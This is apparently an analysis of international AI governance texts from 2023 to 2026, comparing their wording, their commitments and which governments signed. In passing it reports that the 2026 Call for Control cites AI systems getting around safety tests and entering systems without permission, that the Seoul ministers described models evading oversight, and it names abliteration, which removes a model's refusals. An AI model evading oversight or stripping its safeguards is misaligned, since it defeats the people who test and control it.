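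| Call for Control | Systems that get around safety tests, exploit vulnerabilities and enter real-world systems without permission | Yes | Call for | Companies, governments, UN members | A possible international institution, without a date |
| Paris Call | Cyber and CBRN misuse, loss of control, removal of safeguards | Yes | Commit, agree, recognise | Governments, researchers and developers | A common evaluation framework and a public repository, without dates |

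Only the Seoul ministerial statement and General Assembly resolution 78/311 set a deadline for a piece of work, in both cases a document. No declaration has yet set a date by which a developer must test a model or a government must pass a law.

### Word counts

The counts below cover the body and section headings of each text, but not the title, footnotes or list of signatories. "Risk" includes "risks" and "risk-based", "inclusive" includes "inclusion" and "inclusivity", and "sustainable" includes "sustainability". "Commit" counts only as a verb, including "are committed". The counts for resolution 78/265 use the draft because, according to a United Nations press release, the Assembly adopted that document. The Paris 2025 statement is compared only on content, not on word counts.

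| Text | Approximate length in words | Frontier | Risk | Safety | Inclusive | Sustainable | Commit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1,100 | 8 | 18 | 12 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| UN resolution 78/265 | 3,100 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 18 | 29 | 0 |
| Seoul Declaration | 700 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 1,800 | 13 | 22 | 20 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| UN resolution 78/311 | 1,700 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 12 | 0 |
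| New Delhi Declaration | 900 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Call for Control | 240 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Paris Call | 900 | 6 | 13 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

Most of the texts use "frontier" either regularly or not at all. The Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul Ministerial Statement, the Call for Control and the Paris Call use it about seven or eight times per thousand words. The Seoul leaders' declaration uses it about three times per thousand words, and the UN resolutions and the New Delhi Declaration never use it.

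The zero counts for New Delhi are a finding, but they also show that word counts can mislead. The final text, as published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), does not contain "risk", "safety" or "harm". It does not contain "inclusive" either, although it is mostly about access to AI. It uses "affordability", "access" and "democratizing AI resources" instead. A researcher who measured the inclusion framing by counting "inclusive" would wrongly rank Bletchley well above New Delhi.

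Many of the counted words are parts of names. More than half of the uses of "sustainable" in resolution 78/265 are in the names of the Sustainable Development Goals and the 2030 Agenda for Sustainable Development, which UN drafters mention out of habit. Two of the six uses of "frontier" in the Paris Call are in the names of earlier documents.

A text can also address a subject without using the usual term for it. The American-sponsored resolution never uses the term "frontier AI", but it encourages states to support the testing of AI systems before deployment. The Call for Control demanded such testing from companies two and a half years later.

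Word counts help check whether a general impression of a text, such as "safety disappeared", matches its wording. Even a perfect count would not show why governments chose a word or what effect it had. One government may accept "catastrophic" because it is alarmed, and another out of politeness to the host.

A coded content analysis, in which several readers sort passages into categories under written rules, would handle synonyms better. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, tags its documents by the risks and strategies they address, and these tags could eventually supply such coding. However, its entry *UNGA Resolution A/78/L.49* (2024) has only a machine-generated summary awaiting review, and the thematic tags are still in progress. The entry also gives the draft's date as the date of enactment.

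### Bletchley and Seoul

The Bletchley Declaration discusses AI's benefits and everyday risks for about 300 words before it turns to frontier AI. It calls fairness, privacy, bias and similar issues "critically important". The fourth paragraph says the most advanced models need separate attention because nobody fully understands what they can do, which makes their dangers hard to predict.

The Bletchley Declaration's attention to frontier models, their misuse and the difficulty of controlling them was new for a text endorsed by so many governments. In *Securing the Future of GenAI*, Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues (2024) compared the declaration with earlier international agreements, such as the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). They found that the earlier agreements already covered all the ordinary issues on its list except manipulated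 or deceptive content. Their comparison was written in prose after a workshop and used no coding scheme, so another reader could weigh the same texts differently.

Christodorescu and colleagues also discussed a code of conduct that the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, had published a few days before Bletchley. They thought it unusually specific about who should act and how. It listed eleven actions for developers, such as publishing the results of tests in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The Bletchley signatories were a far more varied group and wrote nothing as detailed. This fits the theory that larger groups reach shallower agreements, although the G7 was writing instructions for companies, while the governments at Bletchley were mostly describing a problem.

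The signatories' promises were cautious compared with their description of the danger. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* states that frontier developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but governments only "encourage" them to be open about how they plan to measure and limit dangerous capabilities. The governments resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks. "As appropriate" or "where appropriate" appears five times, each time leaving the judgement to whoever has to act. The signatories also accepted that their national policies might differ. A government could therefore honour the declaration by taking the warning seriously and studying the problem, without ever regulating a developer.

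The word "inclusive" appears six times in the same declaration. Three of those uses concern who takes part: governments would work together "in an inclusive manner", support an "internationally inclusive" research network and hold an "inclusive global dialogue". Other passages are about sharing AI's benefits with developing countries. Inclusion was already part of the text that began the summit series, and the hosts of later summits expanded it.

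In Seoul, safety became one of three official goals, all listed in the title of the UK Government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). The leaders mentioned frontier AI in only one sentence, where they recognised developers' particular responsibility and noted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a separate set of company pledges. They named no specific harm from frontier AI. In the more practical annex, they described steps that "may include" sharing information about models, exchanging tests and monitoring safety incidents, and stated an ambition to build an international network for the science of AI safety.

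The ministers were much more specific the next day. They named biological and chemical weapons, described how a model might evade oversight and planned to work out the thresholds at which frontier risks would become severe. They wanted proposals ready before the summit in France, nine months later. The Australian Department of Industry, which published the three Seoul texts, counts ten countries and the European Union as signatories to the leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the European Union as signatories to the ministers' statement. The larger group therefore signed the more detailed text on frontier risk, whereas the simplest version of the trade-off between breadth and depth would predict the opposite. This is only one pair of texts, and leaders often leave details to their ministers, but it shows that a few dozen varied governments could agree on a fairly precise account of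 the danger.

The ministers' statement uses weaker verbs for safety than for innovation and inclusivity. It uses "committed" four times, twice on innovation and twice on inclusivity, including for helping researchers and small firms get AI resources and for promoting AI education. In the safety section, the ministers "recognize our role" in setting up frameworks, "plan to share" good practice and "aim towards" compatible testing. That section is longer and more detailed, but a signatory could satisfy much of it by acknowledging that it had a role. Governments may have found it easier to commit to education, which most of them already support, than to rules for an industry that few of them host.

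### The two UN resolutions

In a UN General Assembly resolution, the preamble gives the Assembly's reasons and the numbered paragraphs contain its requests. In the American-sponsored text, the harms from AI are in the preamble. The numbered paragraphs mostly concern access, funding, infrastructure and national rules, usually with "encourages" or "calls upon" and a reminder to respect national circumstances.

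The draft resolution that the UN General Assembly adopted in March 2024 contains one request stronger than anything in the summit declarations up to that point. It calls on all UN members, including governments that use AI for surveillance, to "refrain from or cease" using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law or that pose undue risks to human rights. However, the request concerns harms already familiar to human rights lawyers, and it would not stop a developer from training a dangerous model.

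The passages closest to frontier risk come later, in a long list of things for states to encourage. The list includes testing before deployment, a way for users and outsiders to report vulnerabilities and incidents, and the sharing of information on "advanced artificial intelligence systems". These are sensible safety measures, but a reader would probably not expect them from the opening paragraphs, which are about development and digital divides.

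The Chinese-sponsored resolution says much less about danger. It says improper or malicious use "could pose potential risks and challenges", hedging with both "could" and "potential" and specifying no risk. By contrast, it says the digital divide "continue[s] to widen" and developing countries must not be "further left behind". The UN General Assembly also asked the Secretary-General to report at its 80th session, which opened in September 2025, on the difficulties developing countries face in AI capacity-building, and to include recommendations.

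The two resolutions still overlap a good deal. In both, the Assembly resolved to bridge AI divides, excluded military AI and asked for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". An American sponsor might read that phrase as protection for American companies abroad, and a Chinese sponsor as a complaint about restrictions on Chinese ones. Wording loose enough to allow both readings helps the Assembly reach consensus, but it also contributes to the difficulty of holding anyone to a resolution.

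### Paris 2025 and New Delhi

Much of the Paris 2025 statement describes work already under way. In the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the signatories said they had "identified priorities and launched concrete actions" to advance the public interest and bridge digital divides. A government commits to little by endorsing actions already launched, however worthwhile they are. The signatories also said that countries must own their "transition strategies" and emphasised open AI models, which others can download and adapt.

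The Paris statement also draws on the UN's vocabulary. The Chinese-sponsored resolution stresses the "need and urgency" of narrowing disparities and helping developing countries with AI capacity, and the Paris statement uses a nearly identical phrase. Its paragraph on trust and safety praises the Bletchley and Seoul summits and notes the voluntary commitments made there, but the only risk the signatories say they will keep addressing is AI's threat to the integrity of information. The statement does not include the ministers' plan for severe-risk thresholds, which was due at this summit. Governments that wanted continuity could cite the praise without any loss to those that wanted a different agenda.

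In New Delhi, the hosts organised the text around seven pillars, called chakras: human capital, access for social empowerment, trustworthiness, energy efficiency, science, democratising AI resources, and economic growth with social good. Each pillar has its own section and at least one voluntary product. The pillar on democratising AI resources has a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI. The economic growth pillar has a collection of successful AI projects that other countries could copy, and the science pillar has a network of research institutions. Human capital has guiding principles for retraining workers and a playbook on workforce development.

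New Delhi therefore produced more named products than Bletchley or Seoul did, but the signatories supported them in weak language. They used "take note" six times and "voluntary" ten times, sometimes with "non-binding". They used "committed" only once, in the closing paragraph, where they said they remained committed to advancing "our shared aspirations".

The trustworthiness pillar has two paragraphs, under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI". Its product is the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice. It could help a country that wants to test frontier models but has little experience of doing so. But the signatories did not say which dangers the tools should test for or who should use them.

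*Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP published in Free Malaysia Today, described the declaration's tone on safety as cautious and gave misinformation, surveillance and the creation of new pathogens as examples of the risks. The declaration mentions none of the three, so readers of the report could easily think that governments had addressed dangers they did not name. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, told AFP that the text was "another round of generic voluntary promises", which is a fair description of its wording.

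### One sentence at two summits

At Bletchley, governments affirmed that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks and of actions to address them" was "especially urgent". The New Delhi draft of 10 February 2026, which the Council of the European Union circulated, notes that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". The final declaration keeps the full sentence containing these words unchanged.

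"Deepening our understanding" and "potential" also appear in the 2023 Bletchley sentence. The drafters may have started from that sentence or used the same stock phrases independently, and it is impossible to tell which from the texts alone. Either way, the wording differs considerably.

The 2026 text gives the idea less prominence than the 2023 text. In 2023 governments "affirm" it as the main point of a sentence. In 2026 it appears in an opening phrase introduced by "noting", before a main clause that recognises the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policy frameworks that enable innovation.

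"These potential risks" in the Bletchley text became "the potential security aspects" in the New Delhi text. "These" refers to the serious and possibly catastrophic harm described in the previous sentence of the Bletchley text. "Aspects" could be good, bad or neutral, and the New Delhi text has no earlier description of danger to clarify the phrase. "Potential" also makes less sense there, because a potential risk is a harm that might happen, but it is hard to say what a potential aspect would be.

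The word "security" can be read more broadly. Several governments have dropped "safety" from the names of their testing institutes, and their officials may take "security" to include much of what "safety" used to cover, such as the risk of AI helping someone make biological weapons. But a minister could equally take "security aspects" to mean protecting AI systems from hackers. Loss of control fits this narrower meaning poorly, since a model can escape its developer's control without anyone attacking it.

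The Bletchley governments also wanted to understand "actions to address them". The New Delhi sentence omits that phrase, so it doesn't suggest that research should lead to action. The policy frameworks in its main clause partly make up for this, but their stated purpose is to enable innovation and promote the public interest, not to prevent any particular danger.

The wording changed from "is" to "remains", which implies that the subject was already important but gives no new reason to pay attention to it. "Remains" would be true even if governments now cared much less about the subject than before.

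The last change, from "especially urgent" to "important", matters most because an important task, unlike an urgent one, can wait. One paragraph earlier, the Bletchley governments had affirmed the "necessity and urgency" of dealing with bias, privacy and other ordinary problems, so "especially" placed frontier risk ahead of subjects they already considered urgent. The New Delhi declaration contains no such ranking.

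The Bletchley signatories justified urgency by citing the rapid and uncertain pace of change in AI and the acceleration of investment. Both reasons were at least as good in February 2026, so the weaker wording is hard to explain as a response to a smaller danger. It is evidence of dilution in the text, though governments could have kept working on frontier risk elsewhere and left it out of this declaration.

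Between the two summits, governments had mostly described other problems as urgent. The American-sponsored resolution stressed the urgency of reaching a global consensus on trustworthy AI and of helping developing countries. The Chinese-sponsored resolution stressed the urgent need to narrow the AI divide. The Seoul ministers wrote of a "pressing need" to consider safety and security throughout an AI system's life, but this general principle would apply to a customer-service chatbot as much as to a frontier model.

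### The two texts of autumn 2026

The Call for Control describes events that had already happened. The version published by the President of the Republic of Finland says that AI systems have "recently" got around testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. In 2023 and 2024, governments had described what frontier models might one day do. Actual incidents give the Call a firmer basis for asking companies to change than predictions would, because a sceptic has to dispute the incidents or explain them away.

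In the Call, the leaders asked companies to develop safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" by qualified evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. They did not ask any parliament or regulator to impose this testing, so the request is less firm than the word "mandatory" suggests. In the next item, they asked governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. A government could fairly cite the Call in support of a testing law, but it has not promised to propose one.

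The leaders asked UN members only to "explore creating" an international institution, which lets a government support the idea without accepting a particular design. Among other tasks, the institution would convene states when AI models cross capability thresholds. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, correctly reported the institution as a possibility but described a body that would "supervise" frontier models and verify compliance. The leaders wrote of enabling verification, which could mean much less, such as developing methods for states to check one another's claims. The article also refers to "agreed-upon thresholds", although the leaders did not say who would set them or what they would measure.

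The Paris Call is nearly four times as long as the Call for Control and divides the work between governments and companies. The signatories use "commit" as a verb nine times in the text on Government.nl, more than in all the other texts in the table combined. Five of the commitments are joint, three are for developers alone and one is for governments alone.

Developers committed to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promised fail-safe ways to shut down "model operations within their control", including before release, when a model is still in training or used only by their own staff and outsiders usually know least about it. "Within their control" leaves a gap for open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download, because a developer can't shut down copies on other people's machines. The signatories acknowledged part of this problem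 by mentioning abliteration, a technique that edits a model so that it stops refusing harmful requests. They then stressed the need to preserve the benefits of open-weight development, as France's guests had done in 2025.

The wording on independent evaluation is more qualified. Developers will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and again "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already lets outside evaluators test its models may have to do nothing more. All the signatories also committed to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised, but this adds no obligation in a country without such standards.

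The only commitment that applies to governments alone is to give whistleblowers secure and confidential channels for raising concerns about systemic risks. Governments only "recognize the need" for clarity about legal responsibility for large-scale damage, partly to give AI companies legal certainty. The companies made more definite promises than the governments, which is unusual for a diplomatic text but perhaps less surprising in one that companies could sign.

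The provisions on incidents start strongly and become more tentative. Governments, researchers and developers are "committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems". In the details, they recognise the value of aligning how they classify incidents, sharing timely information on serious cyber and AI control incidents, and exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. Earlier, they call for "tangible and immediate results" in incident reporting, without giving a date or saying which office would receive the reports.

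Both autumn texts keep some of the inclusion framing. The Call for Control says countries in every region should have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation, and the Paris text says testing methods and results should be more accessible across regions. In these passages, inclusion supports the work on frontier risk, because a country that can evaluate a model does not have to rely on its developer's claims. The New Delhi text also supports sharing tools and benchmarks, but does not direct them at frontier models.

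The Paris signatories listed earlier efforts they were building on, including the G7's Hiroshima process, the company commitments from Seoul, a UN Security Council meeting and the Call for Control. The list omits the Paris 2025 statement and the New Delhi Declaration, even though France hosted the Paris summit and had endorsed the New Delhi text. These omissions are at most limited evidence that the broad declarations were not steps toward this one, because the list is explicitly incomplete and also omits the Bletchley Declaration.

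## Who signed, who refused and the reasons given

Nine governments had signed the Paris Call by the day after its launch, while 86 backed the New Delhi Declaration within days of its summit. Their different subjects are an obvious reason for the gap, since almost every government would like better access to AI and fewer want to discuss losing control of it. The two hosts also invited different people and asked them for different promises, and either difference could also explain part of it.

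### The lists and their dates

The table below tracks ten actors across the summit texts and the two texts of autumn 2026. It omits the 2024 UN resolutions, which the General Assembly adopted without a vote. "No" means only that the actor's name was not on the list by the date at the top of the column, or by the date in the cell if it has one.

| Actor | Bletchley, Nov 2023 | Seoul leaders, 21 May 2024 | Seoul ministers, 22 May 2024 | Paris 2025, Feb 2025 | New Delhi, Feb 2026 | Call for Control, 25 Sept 2026 | Paris Call, 10 Nov 2026 |
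|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| China | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| India | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No (22 Sept) | No |
| France | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| European Union | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Commission president | No |
| Canada | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
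| Japan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No (22 Sept) | Yes |
| Norway | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Finland | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only France and Canada are on every list. The Call for Control lists Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, for the European Union. Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026), a Turkish-language report, points out that her support does not mean that every EU member backs the Call. Italy and Poland were missing from it.

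The totals changed quickly, sometimes within a day.

| Text | Countries | Others | Date of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 28 | European Union | November 2023 |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders) | 10 | European Union | 21 May 2024 |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 | European Union | 22 May 2024 |
| Paris 2025 statement | 58 | European Union, African Union Commission | February 2025 |
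| New Delhi Declaration | 86 | Two organisations | February 2026, with a later count of 91 signatories in all |
| Call for Control | 20, then 21, then 26 | President of the European Commission | 21, 22 and 25 September 2026 |
| Paris Call | 6, then 9 | Companies and research groups | 9 and 10 November 2026 |

Sources gave at least three totals for the signatories of the Paris 2025 statement. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported 58 countries, the law firm Pinsent Masons reported 60 "states and territories", and CSIS reported 61 countries and regional blocs. The list published by the Prime Minister of Canada has 60 entries, 58 of them countries, including the Vatican. An early copy of the AI Action Summit declaration lists Estonia twice, which may explain the count of 61. The French presidency also told reporters that more countries might sign in the hours after the event, according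 to a Reuters story in ThePrint.

The September list is also easy to miscount. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) announced 22 leaders from 20 countries, because the 22 include two Finns and von der Leyen, who does not lead a country. Stanciuc counted 21 countries a day later, and France joined on 23 September. By 25 September, Perspektif had found 26 on the Norwegian government's updated list.

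By the morning of 10 November, Government.nl had added the United Kingdom, Japan and Sierra Leone to the original six countries on its list of Paris Call signatories: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), a news report from that evening, still gave only the original six. The Dutch government's version also differs from the one published by the Prime Minister of Canada. It omits one company, Sakana AI, and adds the word "verification" to a sentence on urgent aims.

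A name on an official list is good evidence that a government was willing to support the wording publicly by a certain date. It is weak evidence of how much the government cared, and no evidence of whether it had to give anything up. A missing name is harder to interpret, because the government may have objected, had no invitation, or needed another week to get an answer from its ministries. For example, Britain's absence from the six-country version of the Paris Call would have looked like a refusal to anyone who did not check for updates after the evening of 9 November.

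### The British and American refusals in Paris

The United Kingdom gave several slightly different explanations for refusing to sign the Paris 2025 statement. City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement* reported the fullest one. A government spokesman said that Britain agreed with much of the declaration, but that it "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security and the challenge AI poses to it. BusinessCloud quoted a statement that the text did not reflect British policy positions on "opportunity and security". The prime minister's spokesperson told Reuters that Britain would sign only what was in its national interest.

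A government worried about "opportunity" might think a text too restrictive, while one worried about "security" might think it too weak. Commentators divided along the same line. BusinessCloud linked the refusal to the Labour government's decision to drop the cautious approach of its Conservative predecessor. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, suggested that the refusal could show a willingness to defend the legacy of Bletchley, and pointed to continued British spending on AI safety research. The fullest official statement supports RUSI's reading, since in it the government asked for more on governance and security and did not complain about regulation. However, a government that wanted to avoid an argument with Washington would also have had reason to choose that explanation, because it was respectable and did not criticise the Americans or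 the French.

The United States did not immediately give a reason for refusing to sign. Vice President JD Vance had spoken at the summit earlier the same day, and many reports cited his speech in place of an explanation. According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, Vance warned that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry" and said governments should put pro-growth policies ahead of safety. According to CSIS, he also attacked two European laws, one on online platforms and one on data protection, and said the United States would not work with authoritarian regimes that use AI for censorship and surveillance.

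Most of this had little to do with the declaration, which regulated nothing and barely mentioned safety. CSIS says American officials reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment, objections that fit the wording better. Pinsent Masons called the precise reasons unclear but noted that parts of the text conflicted with the new administration's direction. China's signature may also have mattered, given what Vance had said about authoritarian partners, though the same administration later signed a text in New Delhi alongside China.

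Critics concerned with AI safety also opposed the statement. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology, called on countries not to sign because it found the text vague and unambitious. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a "missed opportunity". Readers therefore cannot tell from the list of signatories whether a country stayed out because the statement had too much international cooperation in it or too little on frontier risk.

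Six of the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley declaration did not sign the Paris statement: Britain, the United States, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. Britain and the United States received nearly all the attention. The other 22 countries signed both texts, even though the Bletchley declaration was mainly about catastrophic risk and the Paris statement was mainly about inclusion and sustainability.

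### Sponsors and votes at the United Nations

The UN record helps explain what the United States objected to. In March 2024, under President Biden, the United States gathered more than 120 co-sponsors, including China, for its resolution on trustworthy AI. In July it supported China's resolution on capacity-building, which had even more co-sponsors. At that point, neither government treated inclusion as its rival's issue.

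The Paris 2025 signatories then reaffirmed their commitment to two UN projects, a Global Dialogue on AI governance and an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly set up both in August 2025, again without a vote. In February 2026, members voted 117 to 2 to appoint the panel's 40 experts, with the United States and Paraguay opposed and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China. The American delegate explained the vote by calling the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and saying that it was not for the UN to dictate how countries govern AI.

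This vote is better evidence of the American government's motive than its absence from the Paris list, because it had to choose between yes, no and abstention on a specific proposal and gave its reason on the record. That reason agrees with the reported complaint about multilateralism a year earlier. It has little to do with how dangerous AI is, since a scientific panel can study catastrophic risk or unequal access equally well.

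In the recorded vote on appointing the experts, only 121 of the UN's 193 members voted yes, voted no or abstained, so 72 took no recorded position. If the Assembly had appointed the experts by consensus, as it adopted the earlier AI resolutions, those 72 would have looked like supporters.

### Why both governments signed in New Delhi

About a week after voting against the UN panel, the United States endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, as did Britain. The American president and the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, were the same as in Paris, so a change of government cannot explain the reversal. Nor can a move away from an inclusion framing, because both texts were mainly about access to AI.

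The American decision to endorse the New Delhi declaration is the easier one to explain. The text was almost entirely voluntary. It omitted the Paris statement's priority of reinforcing cooperation in international governance, and it treated energy more as a matter of efficiency than of environmental protection. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said at the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. He could still endorse the declaration because it gave foreign and international bodies nothing to administer.

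The United States also had reasons to please the host. During the summit India joined Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on the supply chains for chips and AI. Refusing India's declaration in the same week would have been awkward. Both the wording and the diplomacy favored signing, and it isn't clear from the signature alone which mattered more. The wording was probably necessary, though, since a good relationship with France had not been enough to get the United States to sign in 2025.

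Britain's signature is harder to reconcile with its earlier explanation. If the government refused the Paris statement because it said too little about security and lacked practical clarity on governance, it should have refused the New Delhi text as well. That text covered security only in general terms and was no clearer about who should govern AI. British officials may have lowered their expectations of summits and moved their security work to other forums, above all their own AI Security Institute. The American position may also have been decisive both times, since Britain refused alongside the United States in Paris but would have been almost alone among its allies in refusing at New Delhi. Britain had also signed a trade agreement with India in July 2025 and had little to gain from a quarrel over voluntary guidelines.

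Up to September 2026, Britain and the United States made the same choice on all six texts in the table. They first differed over the Paris Call, which Britain had signed by 10 November and the United States had not, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. Four of the six matching choices were signatures that nearly every close ally also gave, so only the two joint absences set the pair apart. Japan and Italy were also absent from one of those two texts, the Call for Control.

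### China's pattern of signing

China signed at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi, and supported both UN resolutions in 2024. It is not on either Seoul list or on the lists for the two frontier texts of 2026. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, describe the Bletchley text as the first major international declaration on AI safety that both the United States and China signed. No text centred on frontier risk has had both countries' signatures since.

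The composition of the group seems to predict China's choices better than whether a text focuses on inclusion or catastrophic risk. China signed where the participants came from every region and stayed out where Western governments and their close partners predominated. It accepted texts about inclusion, but it also endorsed the warning about catastrophic harm at the Bletchley meeting, to which Britain had invited it despite objections from some British politicians.

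The signatories at Seoul depended heavily on who was invited to each session. The *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), an annex to the leaders' declaration, lists the participants as the G7 countries, Australia, South Korea, Singapore and the European Union. China took no part in the leaders' session, so its absence from their declaration is not a refusal. India was also absent, and nobody took that as opposition to AI safety. China's absence from the list at the next day's ministers' session, which includes India, is more informative, because Chinese representatives attended and China could have signed the ministers' detailed account of frontier risk.

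Both frontier texts were open to later signatures in 2026, so China could have asked to join, but it would have been endorsing a text that others had already settled. The Norwegian and Finnish leaders wrote the Call for Control and collected supporters among governments they knew. France held its November meeting, mostly by video, with about 50 leaders, executives and experts. The American government was in much the same position as China with the Call for Control, but it took part in the November meeting, so its absence from the Paris Call comes closer to a deliberate choice.

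*The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) describes leaders and aides who thought Washington was reluctant to address the risks of a technology that was driving American growth. Jonas Gahr Støre, the Norwegian prime minister, said he heard the American president say that only beating China mattered. This is one side's account of the other's motives, but such reluctance would explain why the two countries with the most frontier developers are both absent from the texts that make the greatest demands of those developers.

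### Texts on military AI

The declarations discussed so far mostly avoid military use, which governments have handled in a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The Netherlands and South Korea co-hosted the first in The Hague in February 2023, where about 60 countries, including the United States and China, supported a short call to action. In Seoul in September 2024, 61 countries, including the United States, endorsed a longer "blueprint for action". China sent a delegation but did not endorse it. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed. The signatories included Britain, France, Germany, Canada, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine, but not the United States or China.

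Support for the REAIM texts fell from 61 signatories to 35, while support for the New Delhi text rose in the same month of 2026. All the REAIM texts have a military and security framing, so framing cannot explain the drop, but their contents moved from general principles towards more concrete practice. Some governments were uncomfortable with the greater detail even though the document was nonbinding. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma in which governments want limits on military AI but do not want to limit themselves more than their adversaries do. This resembles the tariff problem in the theory of deep agreements.

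The extra detail wasn't the only change between Seoul and A Coruña, because strained relations between the United States and Europe also made some delegations hesitate. The comparison is also limited because most signatories of a text on frontier AI have no frontier developer to restrict, while every state that signs a text on weapons restricts its own armed forces.

### Whether framing decides who signs

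Framing alone did not decide who signed. In the four clearest reversals in the record, a government signed one text after not signing an earlier one with the same framing, so it was responding to something other than the broad subject. The United States and Britain refused one text on inclusion and signed the next. Britain and Japan did not sign one text on catastrophic risk in September but signed another, with a stronger security element, in November.

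Framing is relevant because governments cited it in their objections. American officials reportedly disliked the references to inclusivity and the environment, and the British spokesman wanted more on national security. But these objections concerned particular passages, and a text can have an inclusion framing without them, as the New Delhi Declaration does. Developing countries also sign texts with other framings. Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan supported the Call for Control on its first day, and Sierra Leone was one of the first nine countries on the Paris Call.

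#### Invitations

Much of the difference in totals comes from who was invited. CSIS reports that the British hosts limited the Bletchley summit to 100 people representing 30 countries, mostly ones with more advanced AI, while France brought in more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries. With only 30 countries represented, Bletchley could not have produced a list of 58, however the declaration was framed. Ritchie and his co-authors count 27 countries in attendance, which matches the 28 on the official list if the host is excluded. Nearly every country at Bletchley therefore supported the text.

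The Paris statement had twice as many signatories but a lower rate of acceptance, since less than 58 percent of the countries with participants there signed it. That figure somewhat overstates the resistance, because some participants were researchers or executives whose governments may not have sent anyone able to sign. Even so, the difference between 28 and 58 signatures doesn't show that inclusion is the more popular subject, because the Paris meeting was larger.

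Norway and Finland are on neither the Bletchley nor the Seoul list. They had shown no reluctance to discuss frontier risk in 2023, but they were not among the 28 countries at the Bletchley meeting. Three years later, they led the strongest appeal on the subject that any group of leaders had yet made.

Personal invitations mattered in 2026 too. Zeff and colleagues report that Støre texted the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, who replied within ten minutes that Canada was in. Carney is unlikely to have consulted his ministries on the exact wording in that time. Canada had signed every earlier text in the series, so its agreement was in character, but Carney was responding to a colleague with a plan more than judging a document. Leaders whom Støre knew less well may have had to wait for their foreign ministries to review the text.

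#### Changes of government

The change of government is the best available explanation for the American reversal between Seoul and Paris. Joe Biden's administration signed the Seoul texts in May 2024. Donald Trump took office in January 2025, three weeks before the Paris summit, where his vice president delivered the speech against excessive regulation. The Biden administration would very likely not have objected to references to inclusivity, since its own UN resolution was full of them.

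The British case is less clear. The Conservatives organised the Bletchley summit and signed in Seoul, and Labour won the July 2024 election, seven months before the Paris summit. Ritchie and colleagues write that Labour had promised to regulate frontier AI development, which the Conservatives had avoided, but had not yet done so when they wrote. The promise fits poorly with the idea that Labour refused to sign the Paris statement because it had lost interest in AI risk.

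By September 2026 Britain had another prime minister, Andy Burnham. Stanciuc notes that in the same week Britain was missing from the Call for Control, Burnham wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20, a forum of the largest economies. A government that hopes to lead its own negotiation may prefer not to endorse someone else's plan for an international institution. That is a guess, but it would fit with Britain signing the Paris Call, which proposed no such institution.

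#### The host

Every host has signed its own text, so it is more useful to compare how other governments treat similar texts from different hosts. Japan signed the French call within a day of its launch but did not sign the Nordic one at first. According to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), in April 2026 President Macron had welcomed and supported Prime Minister Takaichi's wish to hold an AI summit in Japan, and the two governments had agreed to cooperate more deeply on the safety and security risks of AI models. Japan thus owed France some goodwill and could hope for further support.

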